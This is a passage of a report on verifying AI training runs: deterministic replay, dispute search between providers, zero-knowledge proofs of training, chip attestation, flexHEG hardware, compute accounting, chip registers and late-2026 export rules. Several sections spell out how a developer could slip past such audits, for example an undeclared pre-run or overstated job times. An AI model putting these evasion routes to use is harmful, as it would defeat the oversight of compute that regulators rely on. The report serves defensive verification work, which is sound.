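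|---|---|---|
| Rounding log (Srivastava and colleagues) | Prover's training | 1.2 to 1.4 times |
| Rounding log (Srivastava and colleagues) | Auditor's repetition | 1.3 to 1.7 times |
| Fixed order (Arun and colleagues) | Training a 1-billion-weight Llama on an A100 chip | 1.7 times |
| Fixed order (Arun and colleagues) | The same on an older T4 chip | 4.7 times |
| Fixed order (Arun and colleagues) | Fine-tuning an 8-billion-weight Llama on an A100 | 2.3 times |

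Arun and colleagues tested RepOps only on single chips and in a 32-bit number format, but developers train large models on thousands of chips and mostly in shorter formats.

### Finding the first step in dispute

Identical bits also make it possible to settle an argument cheaply. Suppose a client pays two companies to carry out the same training run and gets two different models back. At least one company is wrong, but the client cannot afford to repeat the run. Verde lets the client, or any other referee with modest equipment, find the culprit:

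1. Each company sends the hashes of, say, 100 checkpoints spread evenly over the run. The referee finds the last one on which they agree and the first on which they differ.
2. Both companies repeat the stretch between those two and send 100 hashes from inside it. They continue in this way until the stretch is a single training step.
3. For that step, both send a hash for every operation, and the referee finds the first operation on which they differ.
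4. If the companies disagree about what the operation was or what went into it, the referee can settle the matter from the agreed model and the earlier hashes. If they disagree only about the result, the referee computes that one operation.

Three rounds of hashes are enough to find the disputed step in a run of a million steps. The companies repeat 10,000 steps after the first round and 100 after the second, which is about 1 per cent of the run. The referee does about a hundredth of the computation needed to run the model.

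Srivastava and colleagues use a similar search with one prover and one auditor. The auditor repeats the whole run and builds its own Merkle tree of checkpoints. The two sides then compare hashes from the root down until they reach the first checkpoint that differs. This also protects the prover, because an auditor who alleges cheating has to name a step that a judge can repeat.

Both methods depend on somebody doing the whole computation a second time. Verde at least doubles the cost, and it guarantees a correct result only if at least one of the companies is honest. Two companies that collude, or that rent the same faulty data centre, can return the same wrong model, and then no dispute arises. Paying twice may make sense for a small fine-tuning job, but it is hard to imagine for a frontier training run. A verifier would more likely repeat randomly chosen parts of such a run and use the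 search only to locate a mismatch.

### Storage

Checkpoints spaced far apart take up less storage but leave longer stretches of training to repeat. For a model with eight billion weights, Arun and colleagues estimate that 20 checkpoints take a few hundred gigabytes and limit the repeated work in a dispute to under 6 per cent of the run. With 100 checkpoints, the repeated work falls to about 1 per cent and the storage rises to a few terabytes.

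These figures count only the weights. To repeat a step exactly, the verifier also needs the optimiser state, the running averages of past adjustments that the training program uses to calculate the next one. Adam, the most common method, keeps two such averages for each weight. If a developer stored the 405 billion weights of Llama 3.1 in a 16-bit format and both averages in a 32-bit format, as Donaghy and colleagues do for their model, one checkpoint would take about 4 terabytes and a hundred would take 400. Storing them would be a small expense compared with a run of 30 million chip-hours. Shavit expects the costs of storage and of repeating work to grow in proportion to the computing used, and thinks developers would accept an overhead of 1 per cent much more readily than 20 per cent.

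### A run that anyone can repeat

The most complete test so far is OPEN-1B, a model with 1.6 billion weights that Donaghy and colleagues trained at Gensyn, which is building a network for training models on other people's chips. Training took about four weeks on 48 H100 chips and used 400 billion tokens. The team extended the fixed order of arithmetic to communication between chips and kept the order of the data the same however many chips were used. They released the data, the code, a hash for every step and a checkpoint for every hundred steps. Anyone can repeat a step of the run on a single machine, including an Apple laptop, and should get the same bits.

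Training was much slower than with ordinary software, which processed 5.2 times as many tokens per second on the full cluster. That ratio excludes hashing, which took about six seconds of a typical 28-second step. Including it raises the ratio to about 6.7. Gensyn expects to remove most of the hashing time by moving it onto the chips. Because training was so slow, the model was trained on only a tenth as many tokens as OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model, and scored 25.4 on average, compared with OLMo's 31.9.

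The final hash proves that the model was trained as declared only if people repeat the steps, though Donaghy and colleagues write that it "definitively proves" this. Until many people do, the hash is a commitment to a run that few have checked. At the speed the system reached on one eight-chip machine, a single H100 would need about 15 minutes to repeat a typical step, a day for the hundred steps between two released checkpoints, and well over two years for the whole run. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many volunteers to certify a few steps each.

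OPEN-1B is also small. Its training compute was about 3.9 × 10^21 FLOP by the rule of six, a ten-thousandth of what Llama 3.1 405B used. A fivefold increase would have raised Meta's 30.84 million chip-hours to more than 150 million, which no developer would accept for the sake of an audit.

Newer work suggests that producing identical bits need not slow training that much. *CertiSum* (2026) trains models in a four-bit number format. The products of such short numbers often fit into a 32-bit total without rounding, so the order of addition doesn't matter. The software determines when this holds and uses slower exact arithmetic when it doesn't. It produced identical results on AMD and NVIDIA chips, even when the work was divided among them differently, and was often faster than ordinary 16-bit training. This helps only developers willing to train in four bits. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU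 Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek made the training software for its V4 model deterministic from end to end. If other large developers do the same for their own debugging, verifiers will get much of what they need without extra work, at least where they have access to the same chips.

### Mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning

Many large models are now mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. *SCOUT* (2026), a system that repeats parts of a training computation to find faulty machines, shows why these models are harder to check. In an ordinary model, the computation has the same dimensions at every step, so a successful check also validates the checkpoints saved after it. In a mixture of experts, the number of tokens reaching each expert keeps changing, and a fault may appear only in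 some cases. SCOUT therefore treats a new checkpoint as a candidate until it has finished a fuller set of checks, which takes more than one cycle. A verifier looking for lies instead of faults would probably have to sample more steps as well.

Reinforcement learning is a bigger problem. The model learns from its own scored attempts at tasks, so the training data doesn't exist until the run is under way. The developer cannot commit to the data in advance, and Choi and colleagues say their protocol does not apply. Shavit had already called this an open problem.

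A developer could log each attempt as the model produces it, and a verifier could then repeat the updates to the weights. But the verifier would also have to re-run inference to check that the model, with its weights at that point in training, wrote the logged text. Developers often generate the attempts with one program and update the weights with another, and the two may round differently even with the same weights. *CertiSum* lists making these two programs match as one of its uses. If both programs were deterministic, a developer could commit beforehand to the tasks, scoring rules and random seeds, and a verifier could regenerate any attempt it chose to challenge.

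## Zero-knowledge proofs of training and inference

A verifier who repeats part of a training run needs the developer's weights and data, or a sealed facility that both sides trust with them. A zero-knowledge proof requires neither. The developer does some extra computation to produce a short file, which the verifier uses to check a statement about hidden data without seeing the data.

A zero-knowledge proof of training proves a statement that is roughly "I have a dataset that matches this published hash, and training on it by this procedure gives a model that matches a second published hash". *ZKBoost* (2026), which builds such proofs for models made of decision trees, defines the two main guarantees. Anyone who can produce a valid proof must have such a dataset and model, and the proof reveals nothing about either beyond the hashes. In the kind of proof used by *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the proof's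 size and checking time also grow more slowly than the computation. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that quick checking is useful even when nothing is secret, because the verifier doesn't have to repeat the work.

A valid proof can mislead someone who misreads the statement it proves. Proving that a model came from a particular dataset does not show that the dataset was lawful or free of dangerous material, unless the developer also proves that the dataset passed a test for this. *zkLLMPoT* proves a narrower statement, that a model with committed weights reaches a claimed value, such as an average error, on chosen texts. A model trained on forbidden data could also pass. The verifier knows the model's architecture, the texts and the value, but not the weights or intermediate results.

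### Earlier systems

To make a proof, the developer rewrites the computation as a long list of equations, called constraints, and proves that it knows numbers that satisfy all of them. Training is harder to prove than inference because the proof also has to cover backpropagation (calculating how much each weight contributed to the error) and the resulting change to the weights.

In *zkDL*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023) proved each training update for a small network in under a second. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give figures for ZKML and zkLLM, two systems that prove inference, and *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) gives figures for VeriLoRA, which proves a kind of fine-tuning. Kaizen dates from the same period, and *A Survey on the Applications of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2024) lists it as *Zero-knowledge proofs of training for deep neural networks*.

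| System | What one proof covers | Largest model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL | A training update on 64 examples | 10 million weights | Under 1 second |
| ZKML | One inference | 81 million weights (a version of GPT-2) | About 1 hour |
| zkLLM | One inference | 13 billion weights | Under 15 minutes |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step | 13 billion weights | About 2 to 4 minutes, depending on the model |

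VeriLoRA comes closest to proving the training of a large language model. It covers LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones. Even so, proving a training step takes about a thousand times as long as running it. At four minutes each, a million proofs made one after another would take almost eight years.

Proving the full training of a frontier model looked less feasible. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate from Baker and colleagues that the proof would take about 500,000 times as much computation as the training. Llama 3.1 405B took the equivalent of 78 days on 16,384 chips, so at that rate the proof would occupy the same chips for more than 100,000 years. The developer would also have to disclose the model's architecture.

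### Exact and rounded arithmetic

Another weakness of all the systems in the table is that they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chips ran. Proof systems use exact arithmetic, partly because it allows shortcuts that rounding would break.

Freivalds' algorithm shows why. Suppose a developer claims that multiplying matrix A by matrix B gives matrix C. Instead of repeating the multiplication, the verifier picks a random column of numbers r and compares A × (B × r) with C × r. Take

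A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], C = [19 22; 43 50], r = (2, 1),

where a semicolon separates the rows. B × r is (16, 22), and multiplying that by A gives (60, 136). C × r is also (60, 136), so the claim passes. If the developer had written 23 instead of 22, C × r would be (61, 136) and the claim would fail. For one typical matrix product in Llama 3.1 405B, the full multiplication takes about 550 billion multiplications and this check about 336 million.

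The two sides of the comparison add the same terms in different orders, so the chip's rounding can make them differ even if nobody cheated. Earlier systems therefore convert the model to fixed-point numbers, which are whole multiples of a small unit, and prove the calculation on those.

The previous section described a machine that keeps three digits and gets 100 when it adds 0.4 to 100 twice. In fixed-point arithmetic with a unit of 0.1, the same sum is 1,000 + 4 + 4 = 1,008 units, or 100.8. A proof that the sum is 100.8 would be valid, even though the machine got 100. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept this discrepancy for inference but reject it for training, where the aim is to show what the chips actually did. The differences would also carry over from one training step to the next, so the hash of the weights in the proof would not match the hash of the real weights.

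The gap would disappear if developers trained their models in exact arithmetic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues mention using 8-bit whole numbers with 32-bit totals, though they know of no frontier model trained entirely that way. The four-bit training in *CertiSum* might also help, because many of its sums need no rounding.

### Proving a sample of what the chips computed

In their June 2026 paper, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose to prove the real, rounded arithmetic, but only for a random sample of it. Their design covers pre-training, the first and usually largest phase of training, for dense models, which use all their weights for every token. It is a blueprint, with measurements of a few parts:

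1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that fixes three things: a specification of the training step, the dataset and the initial weights. The specification lists the model's operations, the number formats, the order of addition, the communication between chips and the random seeds.
2. The auditor picks random examples from the committed dataset. The developer runs one full training step on them and proves that it followed the specification. This "genesis proof" ties the commitment to a computation that the developer's chips can really carry out.
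3. During training, the chips hash six sets of intermediate results in each layer at every step. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, so it would need 756 such hashes per step. The developer publishes them in a chain that fixes their order.
4. A device on the network, ideally one that the auditor owns, hashes the traffic between machines. Without this independent witness, the developer could publish a consistent set of hashes for a run that never took place.
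5. Once the developer can no longer change the chain, the auditor picks steps and entries at random. The developer repeats the necessary computation from stored weights and proves that the chosen entries follow from the committed inputs. Where an entry also crossed the network, it has to match the witness's record.
6. Each of these step proofs carries a running total of training compute. The proof fails if the total exceeds a limit that the developer declared at the start.

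The program that checks the entries runs in a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that proves a program ran correctly. It takes numbers from the developer, checks that they match the hashes and recomputes only the sampled entries instead of repeating the training, using the same rounding as the chip. Each multiplication and its addition together take about 90 constraints, and these operations account for more than 99 per cent of the proof.

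The finished proof is about 200 kilobytes, and a laptop can check it in milliseconds. The auditor can work out the number of layers and the approximate size of the model but never sees the specification, the weights or the data. This mostly answers the objection about disclosing the architecture.

### What a sample of 4,605 entries can miss

The matrix product mentioned above has 33.6 million entries. Proving all of them would take about 5 × 10^13 constraints, so the auditor picks a sample of 4,605 entries. If 1 per cent of the entries are wrong, the chance that the auditor picks only correct ones is 0.99^4,605, or about 10^-20.

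That figure is for one matrix product that the auditor has already chosen to check. The chance of missing something elsewhere in the run can be far higher:

| What is wrong | What the auditor samples | Chance of missing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the entries in one matrix product | 4,605 entries | About 10^-20 |
| 0.1% of the entries in one matrix product | 4,605 entries | 1% |
| 1% of the entries in one attention output | 500 entries | 0.7% |
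| 1% of the steps in a run | 1,000 steps | 0.004% |
| One step in a run of 100,000 | 1,000 steps | 99% |

The third row has a smaller sample because recomputing each attention output, which relates tokens to one another, takes much more computation. The last two rows assume that checking a false step always exposes it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues themselves call the scheme "detection-grade". It should catch cheating that affects much of a run, but not a developer who plants something in a single step.

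The low cost they quote is also for a different audit from the 1,000-step one in the table. They estimate $326,000, or about a third of a per cent of a $100 million training budget, for 10,000 checks of single operations, 600 checks of one to six layers and only ten checks of a full step. Checking 1,000 steps in full would cost about $14 million. If 1 per cent of the steps are bad, ten full-step checks have less than a 10 per cent chance of including a bad one. The smaller checks reach many more steps, but how much they add depends on whether they cover the part of the step where the cheating took place.

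### Measured and estimated costs

The total overhead of 2 to 10 per cent combines one set of measurements with several estimates:

| Item | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making the training deterministic | 1.6% for sequences of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% for 4,096 and 8.2% for 8,192 | Measured on a 7-billion-weight Llama with eight H100 chips |
| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5–1.5% | Estimated for improved software; a simpler version added 1.6–3.3% |
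| The mixture of checks above | 0.33% | Estimated from an assumed proving speed |
| Total burden on training at 405 billion weights | 2–10% | Estimated |
| Time to a deployable proof of concept | About 36 months | Estimated |

The measured slowdown from determinism is far smaller than OPEN-1B's fivefold slowdown, probably because this design only has to repeat the computation on the same kind of chip that ran it.

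The measurements may not carry over to a frontier run. The test used eight chips and split the model's data among them in a way that was easy to make deterministic. Large runs usually also divide single operations among chips, which then combine their results in every layer. The only repeatable settings that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found for large transfers cut the speed of this communication by 64 to 89 per cent. They say that even the faster setting could add 6 to 10 per cent to the time for each step, though they expect the real effect to be smaller and custom software to remove most of it. If the software does not, the total added time could approach 20 per cent.

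The amount of compute the proofs need is uncertain too. The estimate assumes that each chip can prove a million constraints per second, a speed that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say may be optimistic and plan to measure. It also assumes 90 constraints per multiplication, but the actual number could be anywhere from 50 to 150.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues claim an overhead about five orders of magnitude lower than the estimate of 5 × 10^5, but they prove much less. By their figures, proving every operation in one training step of Llama 3.1 405B would take 1,024 chips about 174 years. Sampling entries within the step reduces this to seven hours, at a cost of about $14,000. That is still about 14 times the cost of the step itself, if a $100 million run has 100,000 steps. The overhead falls to a few per cent only because the auditor leaves nearly all the steps unproved. Both estimates could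 therefore be right, since the higher one is for a complete proof and the lower one is for a spot check.

A regulator probably needs a spot check, so the cost of a zero-knowledge proof should be compared with that of other spot checks, such as repeating random stretches of the training run in a sealed facility. Repeating a step costs about as much as training it did, so a zero-knowledge proof of a full step costs roughly 14 times more than repeating it. With the proof, the weights and data never leave the developer's machines, and no one has to build a facility that both sides trust. Rival governments might well pay extra for that, but a company that already lets an auditor into its offices has less reason to.

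### Has anyone proved backpropagation?

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list thirteen open problems and call a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation the riskiest of them. They write that nobody has demonstrated such a proof for a model with a million parameters or more.

Taken literally, that claim is wrong. Three years earlier, Sun and colleagues had proved training updates, including backpropagation, for a network with ten million parameters. VeriLoRA proves backpropagation through a model with 13 billion parameters, although only the small set of added weights changes. The paper describes both systems in its review of earlier work.

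The problem's detailed entry makes a narrower claim, that nobody has proved backpropagation for a full language model in the floating-point arithmetic that chips use. The earlier systems do not contradict this, because they all used fixed-point numbers. The goal is to prove backpropagation for a transformer (the usual design for language models) with at least a million parameters, with proved results that match the chip's bit for bit.

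A fundamental obstacle to proving backpropagation would force Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues to redesign the protocol. The two earlier systems make such an obstacle less likely because they show that the structure of backpropagation can be proved at scale, but doing so with the chip's own rounding remains untested.

Two other problems are on the critical path. The first is to make the backward pass of attention repeatable with a slowdown of less than 5 per cent. Current software slows that operation by 23 to 82 per cent. The second is to match the traffic on the network cables to the arrays of numbers that the developer committed to. The communication software often sends partial sums, in a layout that depends on its settings, so the network record cannot yet be compared directly with the hashes. Traffic between chips inside one machine never reaches the recording device.

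The design does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or runs spread over several data centres. For mixture-of-experts models, the developer would also have to commit the choice of experts for each token at every step. For reinforcement learning, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest starting with mathematics and coding tasks that a fixed rule can score, which avoids having to verify the training of a second model that awards the scores. Runs spread over several data centres are a problem because different parties may control the cables between them.

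Another unsolved problem is distinguishing hardware errors from deliberate changes. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect between 100 and 1,000 silent hardware errors in a training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's, and they do not yet have a statistical test to tell the two apart.

### Keeping a run below a compute limit

The most immediate use is to check that a run stayed below a legal threshold. The rule for the running total is simple:

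total after this step = total after the previous step + compute in this step ≤ declared limit.

The compute in each step is calculated from the committed specification, so a developer could under-report it only by doing something the specification leaves out. Most ways of doing so are easy to detect. If the weight matrices are larger than declared, the entries the auditor opens will not fit the committed tree. Extra layers create extra network traffic, and the auditor can detect extra steps by comparing the number of network exchanges with the length of the chain. If a developer trained on twice as much data as it committed, half the steps would use examples from outside the committed dataset, and seven random checks would have a 99 per cent chance of finding one. If the excess were only 10 per cent, the same chance would require 49 checks. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that such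 an audit would cost $15,000 to $25,000, far less than a general audit of the run.

A developer could still get round the limit, because the commitment fixes the initial weights but does not show that they were random. The developer could spend 9 × 10^24 FLOP on an undeclared run, commit the resulting weights as its starting point, and spend another 9 × 10^24 under audit. The audited total would stay below the European threshold of 10^25, although the finished model had taken 1.8 × 10^25. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave proving the origin of the initial weights to a later version. Generating the weights from a seed that the developer cannot choose would probably close this gap. Choi and colleagues derive such a seed from the hash of the dataset.

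No refinement of the proof can reveal a run that the developer never committed, even one on spare chips in the same data centre.

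## Records signed by chips, and accounting for every chip-hour

A verifier who wants to rule out undeclared runs has to account for all of an operator's chips, including those that supposedly did nothing of interest. If each chip signed a statement of how much work it had done, the verifier could add up the amounts and compare the total with the declared jobs. Current chips can sign statements about what they are and which software they loaded, but not yet a trustworthy count of their work.

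### How a chip signs a statement

A statement of this kind is called an attestation. It depends on a pair of keys. The chip signs with a private key that should never leave it, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge one. Designs vary, but the usual procedure is this:

1. During production, the manufacturer gives the chip a private key. It also signs a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip of a particular model.
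2. When the chip starts, built-in code hashes the software as it loads. Engineers call these hashes measurements.
3. The verifier sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs a report containing that number and the measurements. An operator therefore cannot reuse an old report.
4. The verifier checks the report's signature against the certificate, and the certificate's signature against the manufacturer's own public key. It then compares the measurements with the hashes of the software it expected, and makes sure that the manufacturer has not withdrawn the certificate.

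If everything matches, a chip with a certified key was running the expected software when it signed the report. The report doesn't show what the chip computed afterwards, unless the software records that too. It also depends on the key staying secret, because someone who extracts the key can sign reports for a chip that is running other software or is in another country. Physical attacks have defeated some commercial secure hardware.

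### What current chips can attest

NVIDIA's H100 has a private key. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, it is unclear how well the chip protects that key, and existing chips are "likely insecure" against the most capable states. NVIDIA also offers confidential computing, which encrypts a job's data so that the machine's owner cannot read it, and lets an outsider confirm which code is running. A frontier training run uses thousands of chips, but *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* reported that, as of April 2025, confidential computing did not yet work for jobs spread over several chips, though NVIDIA had suggested that its next generation would support them.

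NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence software, generally available since May 2026, collects readings from chips through a program on the customer's servers and sends them to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the software works with three generations of chip: Hopper (which includes the H100), Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Only Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips also provide a cryptographic attestation, which confirms that the components are genuine and that nobody has altered their configuration. For Hopper chips, a verifier has to trust readings from a program on a machine that the operator controls.

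None of this provides a signed total of training compute. The H100 has counters for floating-point operations, memory accesses and traffic to other chips, as Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, and a regulator could use them if the operator cooperates. But engineers designed the counters for debugging, and they are accessible through the chip's firmware, so Ansari considers them the weakest basis for a meter when the operator might cheat. A tamper-resistant meter still needs research, and Ansari cites a review that found no working prototype.

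### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

A proposed hardware design called the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, could produce such a count. A second, simpler chip called a guarantee processor would sit between the AI chip and the outside world and could read all data and instructions going in and out. A tamper-resistant enclosure would hold both chips and the memory. If someone tried to open the enclosure, a separate circuit would wipe the private key and could also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

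The guarantee processor could then issue signed receipts for workloads. In a large training run, each processor would count the operations on its own chip and sign the subtotal. The processors would exchange these subtotals and sign a combined statement, for example that training the model took less than 10^25 FLOP. The verifier would learn whether the run stayed below the limit but not the exact figure, the weights or the data.

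The same hardware could enforce rules as well as record what happened. For example, it could stop a run above a certain size unless the developer had a valid licence. The owner might set the rules, or a group of states might have to agree on them.

A single controlling processor is easier to protect, but it is also a single point of failure, and Ansari notes that nobody has published how much passing all the chip's traffic through it reduces speed. An alternative design spreads about 10,000 small security blocks across the AI chip. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use at most 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion transistors. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks instead of one processor, but the blocks would have no protective enclosure.

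Both designs are years away. The first two rows of the table give estimates from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, and the last row gives an estimate that Ansari cites.

| Change | Development | Further time to spread |
|---|---|---|
| Secure processor and enclosure added to existing chips | 1–2 years | About 1 year |
| New AI chips with stronger security | At least 2 years | More than 1 year |
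| Governance mechanisms built into AI chips | 18 months to 4 years | About 4 years |

On the last row's figures, a programme that began in January 2027 would reach widespread use between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Adding hardware to existing chips would be faster, partly because a guarantee processor can be much slower than an AI chip and so is easier to make. But somebody would first have to find every chip, and installers would need physical access to each one.

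### Why rivals may not trust each other's chips

Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit training runs and to rely on signed receipts from American-designed chips. Chinese officials might suspect that the designer had kept copies of the keys, which would let American developers forge receipts. They might also worry that the guarantee processor leaked model weights. American officials would have the same doubts about Chinese chips. They would also have to consider that a government with its own chips in its own buildings could spend years and billions of dollars trying to extract a key.

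The flexHEG proposal addresses the fear that chips could have hidden functions by making the design open source and letting every party monitor the supply chain. A published design doesn't show whether the factory followed it when making a particular chip, so the parties would probably also have to inspect the factories and take finished chips apart.

Firmware updates are another source of distrust. Under the proposal, a chip might stop working unless it installed new firmware about every three months, so whoever controlled the updates could shut down another country's data centres. Requiring several states to approve each update would reduce this risk but could let one state block an urgent security fix.

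Ansari argues that tampering need not be impossible as long as inspectors would notice it. Nuclear inspectors already use seals this way. This seems more achievable than a chip that no government can break into, but inspectors would have to visit the chips, which remote attestation was supposed to make unnecessary. Other designs take their evidence from cables and power lines instead, so that no one has to trust the chip.

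### Adding up the chip-hours

Compute accounting can begin without new chips. It works like an audit of a warehouse, with chip-hours as the stock:

1. The verifier counts the operator's chips and multiplies by the length of the period to get the available chip-hours.
2. The operator lists every job, with the chips it used and the time it took, and declares any idle time.
3. The verifier checks a sample of the jobs, for instance by repeating parts of them, and looks for evidence that the idle chips really were idle.
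4. The verifier subtracts the time it can account for. If the remainder is too small for a forbidden run, the operator passes.

Take a cluster the size of the one that trained Llama 3.1 405B, with 16,384 H100 chips, over 90 days. At 40 per cent of peak speed it performs about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP per second, and 90 days are about 7.8 million seconds, so

6.5 × 10^18 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

If the operator cannot explain 10 per cent of the chip-hours, the missing work could amount to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the EU threshold. That looks safe, but the unexplained work can build up over time and across sites:

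| Chips and period | Work at 40% of peak | 10% unexplained | Share that would reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cluster, 90 days | 5.0 × 10^25 | 5.0 × 10^24 | 20% |
| One cluster, one year | 2.0 × 10^26 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 4.9% |
| Ten clusters, one year | 2.0 × 10^27 | 2.0 × 10^26 | 0.5% |

A verifier cannot treat each quarter separately, because an operator could save a checkpoint at the end of one quarter and continue the hidden run in the next. It also cannot treat each building separately if the operator can divide a run among several. For ten clusters over a year, the operator would have to account for more than 99.5 per cent of its chips' time. An honest operator may find that hard, because it would need good evidence of what its chips were doing during every interruption.

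The result also depends on the assumed speed. At their full listed speed, the chips could do 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP in the unexplained 10 per cent of the first 90 days, which is over the threshold. No large run gets close to full speed, but a verifier might want to assume more than 40 per cent of it to leave a margin.

A dishonest operator could also hide a run by overstating how long its declared jobs took. Suppose it says its chips ran at 30 per cent of peak when they can reach 40. It could finish the declared work in three-quarters of the time and spend the rest on a hidden run of about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The job list would still account for every chip-hour. To catch this, the verifier has to check how fast the jobs can run as well as whether they took place.

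Some data centres could avoid most of this work by limiting the connections between chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes dividing chips into pods of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each pod and slow ones outside it. The slow connections could carry a model's answers but would be too slow for ordinary training across pods. A single pod of H100s at 40 per cent of peak would need more than six years to reach 10^25 FLOP. Inspectors could check the network equipment and install cameras without seeing any code. But the limits might hinder legitimate work with images and video, and better methods of training over slow connections would make the limits less effective.

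### A register of chips and buildings

Accounting covers only the chips on the verifier's list. An operator with 16,384 declared chips and another 16,384 in an undeclared building could account for every hour on the first group and train whatever it liked on the second. The verifier therefore needs a register of chips, their owners and the buildings that house them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that seven include a chip register.

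A basic register needs no new technology. Owners report each chip's identity and location to a central body and update the entry when they sell or move the chip. Inspectors visit the declared sites and check that a random sample of the listed chips is there. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that such a register could be ready in under a year. Sampling will expose an operator that has moved many of its listed chips elsewhere, but it can't find chips that were never listed. New chips can be registered at the factory, because fewer than 20 facilities make the most advanced ones.

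Existing chips are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified data centres holding only 15 per cent of the total. Hundreds of thousands of chips, and possibly millions, have no known owner, and 100,000 would be enough for six clusters the size of Meta's.

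Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Running at 40 per cent of peak performance, 10,000 H100s reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about a month. A data centre near the limit of satellite detection could therefore train a model above that threshold before anyone noticed the building.

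### Chip-location rules in late 2026

The United States is close to requiring location checks on exported AI chips. On 3 December 2026, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee approved adding the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that he was the last lawmaker whose consent the measure needed. Congress had yet to pass the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

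Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a June version of the Act, shows what it might require, although the final wording may differ. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a security mechanism for exported AI chips. On-site audits, statements by a trusted company that it still controls the chips, and location checks by ping would all qualify. In a ping check, a server at a known place sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is within a certain distance of the server.

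This would fall well short of a register for compute accounting. Under the June text, Commerce "may" keep a record of each chip's location and end-user, but doesn't have to. Chips inside the United States are exempt. The text also rules out compulsory kill switches and location mechanisms that need physical changes to the hardware, so it would not advance flexHEGs.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) argues that the record of exported chips should be compulsory because it would help to verify a later treaty. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also objects that an earlier version of the act called for "periodic" audits instead of random ones. The June text still says "periodic". An operator that knows when the auditors are coming can bring chips back in time to be counted.

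Industry has disagreed about whether tracking is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Congressman Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the Act, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that NVIDIA did not respond to requests for confirmation.

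NVIDIA's later decisions support Foster's account. Fleet Intelligence was optional at first, and Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, thought it unlikely to stop smuggling because operators could decline to use it. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced it would make the software compulsory for neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips and that NVIDIA also plans physical inspections after delivery. If Epoch AI's count is comparable, 100,000 is about half a per cent of the world's frontier chips. NVIDIA has not said when the requirement takes effect, how it will verify locations or what happens to a company that refuses.

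It is also unclear who will look at the data. Weeks before the announcement, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that NVIDIA did not automatically receive location data from every customer using the software. NVIDIA says the purpose is to let customers show where their chips are when American officials audit them, so the records will matter only if those audits take place.

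Even an accurate location does not show who is using a chip, since a customer in another country can rent it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. To enforce the rule, officials will need to know which customers used which chips and when. Cloud companies already keep much of this information for billing, but each has only its own records, and a customer can split its work among several companies.

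## Evidence from outside the chip: network taps and current sensors

Almost everything an AI chip does has effects outside the chip. Requests and answers travel along network cables, and the chip draws more or less electricity depending on what it computes. A verifier can attach its own equipment to the cables and power leads, so the evidence doesn't depend on the operator's chips or software. The network equipment described here exists only as designs. Researchers have tested the electrical sensors, but only on one chip at a time.

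### One request, from the cable to the verdict

Cankaya has drafted a system for rival governments that starts from the cables. It divides a data centre into units, such as groups of a few hundred chips, and lets each unit communicate with the outside only through a monitored cable. Suppose a customer asks a model to summarise a contract:

1. The request enters the unit through the monitored cable, and the answer leaves the same way. A network tap (a device that copies or fingerprints the traffic on a cable) sees both, mixed up with file transfers, engineers' logins and other customers' requests.
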